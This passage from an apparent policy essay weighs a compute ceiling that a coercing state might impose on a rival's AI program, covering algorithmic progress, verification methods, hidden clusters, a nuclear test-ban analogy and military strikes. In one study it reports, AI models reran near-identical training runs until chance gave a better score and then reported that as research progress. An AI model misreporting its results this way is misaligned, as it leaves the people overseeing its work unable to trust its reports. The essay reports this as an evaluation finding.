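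In August 2026, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the decline. OpenAI considers this consistent with researchers moving their work to models outside the restriction, and says that compute under new controls will naturally be put to other uses. One week at one company is limited evidence, and it does not show whether the displaced work was as productive. Still, an aggrieved government with idle chips would have at least as much reason to use them.

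A ceiling might speed up the search for better methods. A developer that can improve its models by adding chips has less need to economise, but under a binding ceiling, efficiency is the main way left to improve training, and the best engineers would probably switch to working on it. Whether the ceiling slows algorithmic progress therefore depends on whether it also reduces the rival's total computing, which a demand that limits only FLOP per run does not do.

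### Research done by AI

The argument that compute constrains research has mostly assumed a fixed supply of skilled people. The argument would be weaker if AI models could do some of those people's work. Because the proposed ceiling lets the rival keep running its existing models, the rival could use them to design and run the experiments that make later models more efficient.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether models could already do this alone. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and asked for a new technique for improving a model after pretraining. They compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, apparently by copying older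 methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, then reported the result as progress. A laboratory that used them would have to check everything they reported. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human paper in training, partly rebuilt the method from memory and did better, but still fell short. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress towards it has been exceptionally fast.

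If the chips were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, the test's 3,000 hours come to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a twenty-thousandth of the proposed ceiling. A limit on large runs played no part in the models' failure, and a better model could try again without coming near that limit.

The results differ for research that people lead with AI help. OpenAI's follow-up report of November 18, *The jagged frontier*, measures how agents speed up its research and where they remain uneven. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents in October completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about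 the agents' judgement and credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining. Advances of this kind erode a fixed threshold by letting developers train more capable models with the same compute.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue against forecasts of an imminent takeoff. One widely used projection puts the length of tasks that agents can complete with 80% success at 33 times what they managed inside OpenAI, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than forecast from June to October. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the related objection that most tests of agents use narrow tasks with easily verified answers. Both are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon run research alone. But g can rise well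 before then if people with agents find improvements faster than people without them.

The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. The 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators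 found most informative.

METR did not estimate g, but a rough conversion is possible if benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute and algorithmic progress has sped up by the same factor as progress overall. With a speedup of 1.9, a g of 3 becomes 3^1.9, or about 8. With the lower estimate of 1.4, it becomes about 4.7. These figures may be too low, because if compute growth kept contributing at its old pace, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than progress overall. At a g of 8, a training run under a fixed ceiling can achieve after about 13 months what previously took ten times as much compute.

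A government that declares a ceiling in the next few years should therefore not count on the historical figure of 3. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The evidence comes from a company under no ceiling, and a rival with fewer chips and weaker models might gain less. But the coercer should not base a settlement on the rival's researchers being slow.

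### A fixed number

The simplest demand keeps the ceiling at 10^26 FLOP for good. Its useful life depends on the safety margin at the start. Let M be the compute that a dangerous system would take with present methods, divided by the ceiling. The ceiling then remains adequate for

t = ln M / ln g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Safety margin M | Years at g = 2.1 | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 10 |
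|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 9.3 | 6.3 | 3 |

If g is 3, cutting the ceiling tenfold adds only about two years and may turn the demand into one for a rollback. No one can yet say which row of the table applies.

A fixed number is still the most clearly bounded of the permanent demands, because the target knows from the first day all the training compute it will ever have to give up. The best model it is allowed to train also improves every year, which makes the terms easier to accept but less and less useful to the coercer.

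### A number that falls on a schedule

The coercer could instead announce a ceiling that falls by a factor of three every year, from 10^26 FLOP at the start to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 1.2 × 10^24 after four. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal also lowered the ceiling as methods improved, but without fixed steps.

The schedule keeps capability constant only if the coercer has guessed g correctly. If g is 10, the permitted capability rises by a factor of 3.3 every year, and after four years it is equivalent to more than 120 times the original compute. If g is 2.1, the largest permitted run after four years is worth a quarter of what it was at the start. A sudden advance like the transformer would temporarily push the permitted capability above the intended level under any schedule.

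The terms are bounded in that every future figure is known in advance, but they take away more over time. After eight years the ceiling would be about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in less than two weeks. A demand that first limited a few giant companies would by then cover university departments, and the coercer would have to look for much smaller hidden clusters. The limits in other clauses would have to fall too. If existing models kept their allowance of 10^25 FLOP for further training, it would exceed the ceiling for new models after little more than two years.

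Scher and colleagues avoid guessing because the parties to their treaty can adjust the thresholds, but a coercer that adjusted its threshold would be making a new demand each time. A schedule published in advance is less accurate but gives the coercer less room to keep asking for more.

A limit on something other than FLOP could account for algorithmic progress automatically. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, the prediction error that a model reaches before reinforcement learning. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A better training method reaches the same loss with less compute, so the limit still applies without anyone having to estimate g. Developers can also watch the loss fall during a run and stop before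 it crosses the limit, which they cannot do with a test of the finished model.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea on behalf of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, and publishes the company's own loss curve. But he lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, and notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what makes them useful. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it, so two governments would have to agree on a common test and trust the result. A loss limit may suit companies that publish their curves voluntarily, but an attacker would have trouble estimating a rival's loss from outside. It can at least estimate compute from chips and dates.

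### A ceiling joined to limits on research

The coercer could also try to reduce g. Article VIII of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty attempts this by restricting research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. It relies on legal prohibitions, with interviews and whistleblowers to help detect violations. If such a ban worked perfectly, g would be 1 and the ceiling would stay adequate indefinitely. In principle, this is the only one of the four demands that could achieve that without becoming stricter each year.

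A ban on making models better is much less attractive as a war aim. Many improvements in training come from engineers who want to save money or prevent crashes, so the ban would cover a large part of their ordinary work. As with "stop seeking superintelligence", an attacker that wanted to keep attacking could almost always find a violation.

The target's engineers can also read about more efficient training methods that researchers in the coercer's country publish, without doing any research themselves. The restriction would hold g down only if the coercer applied it to its own companies and persuaded other countries to do the same. It would then be closer to the MIRI treaty than to a demand on one rival.

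MIRI warns that restrictions on research would become harder to verify if the ability to automate AI research spread widely. Investigators can interview employees, and some employees will report a secret project, but a small team directing many AI agents leaves investigators fewer people to interview.

A narrower demand, modeled on MIRI's approved list for monitored runs, might serve a coercer better. MIRI's list would admit only methods older than the treaty. A similar demand would let the target's researchers study what they liked but forbid them to use new methods in large runs. Lawyers could attach a list of permitted methods so that the target would know how to comply.

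The list of permitted methods would be hard to keep complete. Better training data can raise efficiency as much as a better network, so the list does little if the developer may change the data. Monitors would also have to read the code of every large run, which exposes far more than a count of operations does. Developers would soon want to add harmless changes, such as support for new chips, and would need the coercer's consent each time. This version is narrower than a ban on research, but it gives the coercer a permanent role in the target's engineering.

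### A ceiling with an expiry date

A coercer who sets a time limit accepts that the threshold will weaken as algorithms improve. For example, the coercer demands that no run exceed 10^26 FLOP for two years, and promises not to attack the program if the target complies. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), the largest permitted run at the end of the term will be equivalent to a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP using the starting methods. If g is 10, it will be equivalent to 10^28 FLOP. The coercer therefore needs a safety margin of about a factor of ten in the first case and a hundred in the second. Judging whether such a margin exists is easier over two years than over twenty, but it still requires a guess about how much compute a dangerous system would need.

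For the target, this is the most limited of the four demands, since it caps the size of runs and expires after two years. A ministry can postpone a large model without dismantling anything, and can tell the public that it has only agreed to a pause. The coercer also has to keep its promise for only two years, which the target may find easier to believe than a permanent promise.

The danger returns when the term ends, possibly all at once. A rival that complied for three years at a g of 3 would end the term with methods 27 times as efficient as when it began. If it had kept buying chips and could by then carry out a run of 10^28 FLOP, its first unrestricted model would have an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^29 FLOP. The coercer could reduce this jump by raising the ceiling in steps towards the end of the term, but it would still face a stronger program than the one it had stopped.

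The coercer therefore needs a use for the delay. Two years might be enough to negotiate a treaty, improve defences against AI-assisted attacks or find better ways to check what a model can do. Without such a plan, the coercer only postpones its decision to attack.

The coercer must also decide beforehand what to tell the target will happen when the ceiling expires. If it promises never to ask again, it gives up the ceiling just as the ceiling is losing its value. If it reserves the right to renew the demand under threat, the target has reason to treat the first term as the start of a permanent limit and to use that term to move its chips out of reach. Offering to negotiate a successor that binds both countries would give the target a better reason to comply, but the coercer would then have to accept a limit on its own training runs.

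## What it would take to verify compliance

A coercer that has promised to stop once its rival complies has to check both that the data centers it knows about have run no training above 10^26 FLOP and that the rival has no hidden data center that could have done so. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other, because accurate records from known sites don't rule out a secret one, and locating every data center doesn't show what the chips inside are computing.

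Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the same division in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They point out that a government that wanted to cheat would choose the route least likely to be detected, so verification as a whole is only about as strong as its weakest part.

Known sites are a problem because the ceiling lets the rival keep its chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s normally used to answer customers' questions could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in two to four weeks, depending on the number format and how efficiently the chips work.

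### Shavit's scheme

Many later proposals build on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which sets out a way to verify that none of a developer's chips took part in a forbidden training run. Software built into each chip would record a fingerprint of the model in the chip's memory at random moments. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors know which chips exist and can pick some at random to check.

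Inspectors pick a chip, read its fingerprints, and ask the developer for the transcript that explains them. If the developer provides one, the inspectors check that the training it describes would have produced the recorded fingerprints, and then that the run was permitted. A developer that cannot explain a fingerprint has probably broken the rule.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If 1% of a country's chips took part in a forbidden run and each kept a record of it, inspectors who checked 230 chips would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.99^230 ≈ 0.90. Smaller runs use fewer chips, so they require larger samples. Shavit estimated that in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching any run of 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

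The number of inspectors needed rises with the number of chips and falls as the compute ceiling is raised. With 20 million chips of the same speed, verifying a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would take about 46 inspectors, and a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would take about 4,600.

The scheme has gaps. A fingerprint from the first 10^26 operations of a run doesn't prove a violation, because those operations are legal, so the scheme guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the limit. Many older chips lack the security features it needs. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, which Shavit had no reliable way to tell apart from training. Some chips would therefore need an exemption, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer opened to inspection.

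### The methods and how ready they are

Later authors added methods that do not rely on a chip's own software. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, including *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Ben Harack and colleagues. The Oxford list is one of the longer ones and includes resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and cryptographic proof of training. Seven of the eight sets include on-site inspectors, but two offer no method for finding hidden chips.

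The readiness ratings below mostly follow *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which graded 20 mechanisms in April 2026. The rating for intelligence comes from Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and supply-chain tracking | Who owns how many chips, and where new ones go | Trade-data analysis works now; a registry needs engineering but no new science |
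| Power and heat readings | That a large computing site exists, and roughly how hard it is working | Ready for coarse readings |
| Network limits | That chips are too poorly connected to train a large model together | Outside limits on cluster size are near; limits built into chips are speculative |
| Re-running declared work | That a declared run really produced the declared model | Needs research |
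| On-chip metering | How many operations each chip performed | Needs research |
| Resident inspectors | That the declared chips are there, and that idle ones are switched off | Ready |
| National intelligence and whistleblowers | That a secret site or project exists | Ready, but of uncertain effectiveness |

Chip registries are feasible because so few companies make advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and track it to a data center.

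Verifiers could check a chip's location by having it answer a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 150 km of the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

A chip registry would help a coercer most if the rival bought all its chips abroad. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China also makes some AI chips itself. A registry kept in Taiwan or the United States would miss those chips unless Beijing opened its factories to inspection. It would also miss any chips shipped before it existed.

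Power readings can show that a site is busy. To detect undeclared work, Baker and colleagues propose attaching sensors to the machines and comparing their energy use with what the declared work should need. In one set of tests, software using signals such as power use and network traffic recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. Those tests took place in a cooperative setting, and nobody has systematically measured how well such software works when the operator is trying to fool it.

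This kind of accounting has to be precise. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 1.2 million H100-days. A site with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million H100-days in a year, so a forbidden run of that size spread evenly over the year would use about 3% of the site's capacity, which good sensors might detect. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use 0.03%, which could fall within ordinary measurement error.

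**Network limits** suit a demand that restricts training but not inference. Inspectors would allow only slow cables between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas copies of a finished model can answer questions separately, so the site could still serve its customers but would have trouble training anything large.

The difference is shrinking, however. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. Slow cables would also do little to stop a site from generating training data for another model, which the broad rule in the written demand counts towards the total.

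Inspectors could monitor the network instead of slowing it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data center and the outside world. Inspectors could then check the operator's account against the recording. They would not have to attach a device to every server, but they would still need methods for interpreting what was recorded.

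**Re-running declared work** is a more developed form of Shavit's transcript check. Inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared run on a separate cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and operate the chips, while the host controls what information leaves the room. The same training run can produce slightly different results on different machines, so the check must allow some tolerance, which a forger could try to exploit. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries as an open problem. Even a perfect check would show only that the declared run took place, so inspectors also need an account of the remaining chip time.

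**On-chip metering** would be the most direct method. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they were designed for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure mechanisms would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began now, they would be in place between 2032 and 2034, well after a two-year ceiling had expired.

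The two sides would also need to trust the same chip to count training compute. American inspectors would be unlikely to accept one designed in China, and a government under American attack would have good reason to suspect one designed in the United States.

**Resident inspectors** need no new technology. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet and American inspectors could watch the gates of certain factories and weigh the vehicles that came out, but could not go inside. Inspectors outside a data center could learn something from its power use, heat and network traffic, but they would probably need access to the machines to be reasonably sure what the chips were doing.

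If nothing else gives enough assurance, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch the chips off while inspectors confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a reliable last resort. But a rival that switches off its chips can no longer use them for inference, which was what made the ceiling on training compute tolerable, and this is a serious drawback for a coercer.

**National intelligence** can address both claims, and the coercer already has it. Spies, intercepted messages and defectors might reveal a hidden site or a false record at a known one. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs could begin fairly quickly, but the programs' value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Recent attacks on their workplace would probably make some employees less willing to help the attacker.

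### How large a hidden cluster would have to be

When Scher and colleagues calculated that 16 H100s need two years, or 730 days, to reach 10^24 FLOP, they assumed that each chip trains with 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed, or about 10^15 operations per second. The assumption is generous to a cheat: at 40% of the chip's 16-bit speed, the same job would take two and a half times as many chips. In general, a run of C operations that has to finish in t days requires

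n ≈ C / (10^15 × 86,400 × t)

In the calculation for H100s, 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The table gives rounded results, using about one kilowatt of power per H100.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | H100s to reach it in 90 days | H100s to reach it in a year | Power for the 90-day cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 13,000 | 3,200 | 13 MW |
| 10^25 | 1,300 | 320 | 1.3 MW |
| 10^24 | 130 | 32 | 0.13 MW |

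Koopmanschap and Barten examined how easily an outsider could find sites of different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one H100) needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Few buildings of that size have such equipment, so the site stands out in satellite images. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

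In one open study, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They caution that this estimate rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The estimate also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is trying to hide one, they would not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

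At a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, a 90-day run needs a cluster just above the size that outsiders can usually find. A violator could fall below that size by spreading the run over a year on 3,200 H100s. At 10^24 FLOP, neither the container holding the chips nor its electricity bill would attract much attention. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for runs that use thousands of chips for several months, so a run of 10^24 FLOP is too small for those methods.

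Chip records help narrow down how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If those chips performed as well as H100s, little more than 1% of them could complete a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. Smaller companies probably have most of them in ordinary use, but a coercer that needed certainty would have to check.

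The ceiling also becomes harder to verify if the coercer lowers it to keep up with better training methods. Suppose it starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls by a factor of three each year. Breaking it within 90 days would take fewer than 10,000 H100s after about three months, fewer than 1,000 after two years and four months, and fewer than 100 after about four and a half years. Newer chips make even a fixed ceiling somewhat harder to check, because they fit the same computing into a smaller building that uses less power.

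Compliance would be easier to verify if the coercer could track every new chip. It would then have to search for hidden sites only once, when the rival accepted the demand, because later chips could not reach a secret cluster unnoticed. The coercer might therefore gain more from access to the rival's chip factories than from better satellites.

### False alarms

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold says he thinks MAIM requires states to observe each other more closely than they are likely to manage. He gives four reasons. Chips and data centers are poor guides to progress, since a new algorithm may matter more. Progress may come too fast for spies to report it in time. The work is spread over many companies and sites. Spying can itself cause a crisis, partly because an agent who checks on a rival's progress can also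 steal its secrets.

A compute ceiling largely removes the first difficulty of verification, judging how close the rival is to superintelligence, because the coercer has to establish only how much computing the rival did. But the coercer still has to make that judgment to know whether the ceiling makes anyone safer. Arnold cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials in January 2025, as a breakthrough that owed much to better algorithms. A monitor who watched only for very large training runs would have missed it too.

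A ceiling on training runs would allow China to stockpile advanced chips, but the stockpile would look much like preparation for a violation. Arnold imagines that the United States sees China stockpiling chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when China is preparing a national cloud-computing service.

The risk of false alarms grows as the coercer looks for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A method that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sites would produce about 3 to 13 false alarms if it covered only sites above 10 megawatts, and about 100 to 300 if it covered all those above 0.1 megawatts.

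Under a treaty, the parties have time to sort out false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors start by asking for an explanation, then investigate, then demand closer monitoring or a temporary pause. A coercer would benefit from including similar steps in its terms. Without them, a bombing campaign could restart because a refrigerated warehouse's steady electricity use was mistaken for a data center's.

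### Inspection by an enemy

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) explains why states often keep arming when an agreement would save them money. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side complies, but the same monitoring can expose a state to attack. If no arrangement can provide enough assurance without exposing a state too much, the states keep arming. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in the great-power rivalries between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after the Gulf War.

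The same problem is acute for a compute ceiling. To show that it has no hidden data centers, the target state has to declare the ones it has, which gives the coercer a list of sites to attack. Scher and colleagues would also gather chips into fewer places, partly to make the chips easier to disable if a party breaks the treaty. The coercer would then be asking a state that has just lost a data center to put its remaining chips where they are easier to attack.

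Baker and colleagues think states could manage this risk. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and declared data centers could be protected physically and by deterrence. The precedent is weaker for coercion because both superpowers had to disclose and both could retaliate. Here, only one side discloses, and the other has already shown it is prepared to attack.

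Baker and colleagues warn that the network monitors and sensors used for verification could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. They recommend simple, public designs that both sides can examine, with strict limits on what the devices can transmit. Those precautions might satisfy a cautious treaty partner, but a government whose training runs had recently failed because of foreign hackers would be harder to persuade.

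Several choices could reduce the exposure. Shavit suggests taking sampled chips to a neutral site, after removing the storage that holds sensitive data, so that foreign inspectors need not enter the data center. The two sides could also use inspectors from a third country. The narrow counting rule would require less access than the broad one. The broad rule is harder to evade, but to apply it, inspectors would have to find out where the training data came from and which models helped produce it. Developers guard that information closely, so the broad rule is also harder for the target to accept.

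### The circularity objection

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this argument is circular, because a state can threaten to punish violations only if it can detect them. If it needs inspections to detect them, it cannot use the threat to obtain the inspections.

MIRI sees one solution, which is to threaten things that have no clear link to dangerous AI until the rival lets inspectors in. It says this appears to be unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. It adds that anything a rival disclosed under such pressure would need very careful checking.

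Hendrycks and Khoja's account of how deterrence develops partly answers this objection, though they do not mention it. In their view, deterrence begins with what each state can do alone. Spies can get into AI companies, whose security is often lax, and large data centers are hard to hide, so a state can learn enough to make a credible threat. The danger of sabotage then gives both sides a strong reason to accept more transparency, which they would otherwise be unlikely to do, and inspections gradually supplement espionage.

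Satellite images can show whether a rival has stopped building a data center or switched one off, so a coercer could enforce either demand without anyone's permission. It could then ask for inspectors as a condition for letting the site reopen. But satellite images cannot distinguish a training run of 10^26 FLOP from a month of inference on the same chips, so enforcing the compute ceiling itself would still depend on access that the rival must grant, unless the coercer has very good spies inside the company.

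Sabotage is also likely to make those spies less useful. A company that discovers a corrupted training run will look for whoever did it, change its passwords and restrict access. The coercer could then lose its best source of information just as it needs to know whether the rival is complying.

### Sixteen years over 150 kilotons

A similar circular problem delayed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty for more than a decade. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in July 1974, and it prohibited underground nuclear weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Like a compute ceiling, it limited a quantity that each side had to estimate from outside.

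Each country used seismometers to estimate the size of the other's explosions. Seismologists work with a formula of roughly this form:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude of the seismic signal, Y is the yield in kilotons, b is a constant of about 0.75, and a depends on the geology of the test site. The rock deep beneath the American site in Nevada absorbs more of the signal than the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would therefore overestimate its yield. An error of 0.3 in a changes the estimate by a factor of about 2.5, enough to make a legal test of 150 kilotons look like one of 380.

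The negotiators had foreseen this and agreed that each side would give the other details of its test sites' geology and the yields of some past tests, so that both could correct their formulas. But the exchange would happen only once both countries had ratified the treaty, and the United States delayed ratification, later arguing that it could not verify Soviet compliance well enough. Both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime.

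From 1984 the Reagan administration reported that the Soviet Union had probably broken the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, but many seismologists disagreed. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded, in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, that the estimated yields were consistent with Soviet compliance.

An experiment in 1988 helped to end the dispute. Soviet scientists came to Nevada in August to measure an American nuclear explosion, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. Besides using seismometers, they lowered cables into holes near the explosives. The shock wave crushed each cable as it spread, and the scientists calculated the yield from the wave's speed. In June 1990 the two governments agreed on new verification rules, including on-site measurements of larger tests,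 and the treaty came into force that December.

A joint experiment of this kind might help with compute too. Each government could carry out a permitted training run of known size while the other tested its sensors and compared its estimate with the true figure. Neither would have to accept permanent inspections. The results would show how large an error to expect, and the two sides could then agree on a margin. The test-ban negotiators had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A coercer that could measure compute only to within a factor of two might likewise decide not to resume its attacks over an estimate of 1.5 × 10^26.

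Nuclear tests were also much easier to verify. Seismometers can detect a large underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away, whereas a training run sends out no such signal. The superpowers could also argue for years, because neither was attacking the other while it waited for better measurements. A compute ceiling that ended a campaign of sabotage would have to be measurable from the start, so the best time for a joint experiment is before any crisis.

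### Limiting hardware instead

Some authors would limit hardware, instead of or in addition to the size of training runs, because machines are easier to count than operations. MIRI's critique of MAIM recommended red lines on hardware, and the draft treaty limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents in addition to limiting training. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes capping computing speed at 10^19 operations per second, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes a cap of 10^20. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, those caps are equivalent to about 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

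A cap on total chips could in principle replace the ceiling on training. A country with no more than 3,200 H100-equivalents could not complete a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year, however it used them. But Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million leading AI chips to China. If each matched an H100, China would have to give up more than 99% of them, along with most of the inference they support. A cap high enough to be acceptable would leave the rival enough chips to break the training ceiling quickly, so inspectors would still have to monitor how the chips were used.

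A **cap on cluster size** is less drastic. The rival could own any number of chips but could not connect more than about 3,200 H100-equivalents closely enough to train a model together. Inference could continue in many separate clusters. The demand would have to define "connected". The draft treaty's definition covers chips in the same place, chips with links above 25 gigabits per second, and chips that work on the same job. As developers get better at training over slow links, inspectors would have to rely more on the last criterion, which again requires knowing what the chips are doing.

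A **halt to advanced chip factories** would be the easiest to check. As of 2023, the world had fewer than two dozen plants for chips more advanced than about 14 nanometres, and satellite images and electricity records can show whether a plant is running. A halt would have little immediate effect because the rival would keep its existing chips. But these typically last only a few years. A more extreme version would also destroy the chips. Scher and colleagues think that if the world gave up its AI chips and the means of making them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others ample time to intervene. They prefer monitoring because it preserves the benefits of existing AI.

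| Test | Cap on total chips | Cap on cluster size | Halt to chip factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target can tell what is asked | Yes, with a common unit | Mostly | Yes |
| Meeting the demand removes the danger | Only if the cap is very low | Unknown, as with a training ceiling | Not while existing chips last |
| It goes on doing so | For longer, since it also slows research | No, as methods and slow-link training improve | Better as chips wear out, if imports stop too |
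| The coercer can check compliance | Partly, because of untraced chips | Well for large sites, poorly for small ones | Best of the three |
| Complying beats resisting | Doubtful | More likely | Doubtful |
| The coercer would stop, and the target believes it | Harder, since the target ends up weaker | Open | Harder, for the same reason |

Demands that are easier to check or longer-lasting also take more from the target. Closing a chip factory affects phones, cars and military equipment as well as AI, and a government that agreed to it would depend on foreign suppliers for years. The closure also wouldn't stop the target from buying chips abroad, so the coercer would have to persuade supplier countries to stop selling them.

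The cap on cluster size might be most useful as a way to prove compliance with the training ceiling. The coercer could keep demanding a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP and offer lighter monitoring to any site that divided its chips into groups of fewer than 3,000 H100-equivalents with only slow links between them. Inspectors would check the cables from time to time and record the traffic between groups, without reading the operator's code. A company could still have a larger cluster if it accepted resident inspectors.

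## Whether force could bring about compliance

An attacker could keep a rival's training runs below 10^26 FLOP by destroying the machines that larger runs require, or by getting the rival to decide against such runs. Schelling called the first method brute force and reserved "coercion" for threats that leave the other side a choice. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was brute force, because it did not require Iraq to agree to anything. Iraq lost the reactor, then put far more people and money into a secret program to enrich uranium.

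*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) contains a fictional case in which a state chooses to comply under threat. An American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war if development continues. To avoid a possibly nuclear war, the United States accepts a slowdown that China can verify, and no data center is bombed. The threat in the story is far larger than any attack on an AI program, so it gives little evidence about whether a limited attack would be enough.

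### Imposing the ceiling by destruction

If China's roughly 1.1 million leading AI chips match the H100 in performance, an attacker would have to destroy more than 99% of them to prevent a training run of 10^26 FLOP for a year. Even an enormous campaign that destroyed 90% would leave 110,000 chips, which could complete the run in about 11 days once engineers had gathered and connected them.

Brute force can impose this ceiling only by eliminating nearly all of a country's AI computing, including the computing used for inference, which the demand allows. A smaller attack can still delay the most capable models, which take much more than 10^26 FLOP to train.

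### A simulation of strikes on AI compute

A simulation of attacks on American and Chinese AI compute estimates how long that delay would be. It uses milestones set by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These include AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers and, later, superintelligence. Each milestone corresponds to an amount of effective compute, and the attacker tries to keep the defender from completing a training run of that size for as long as possible.

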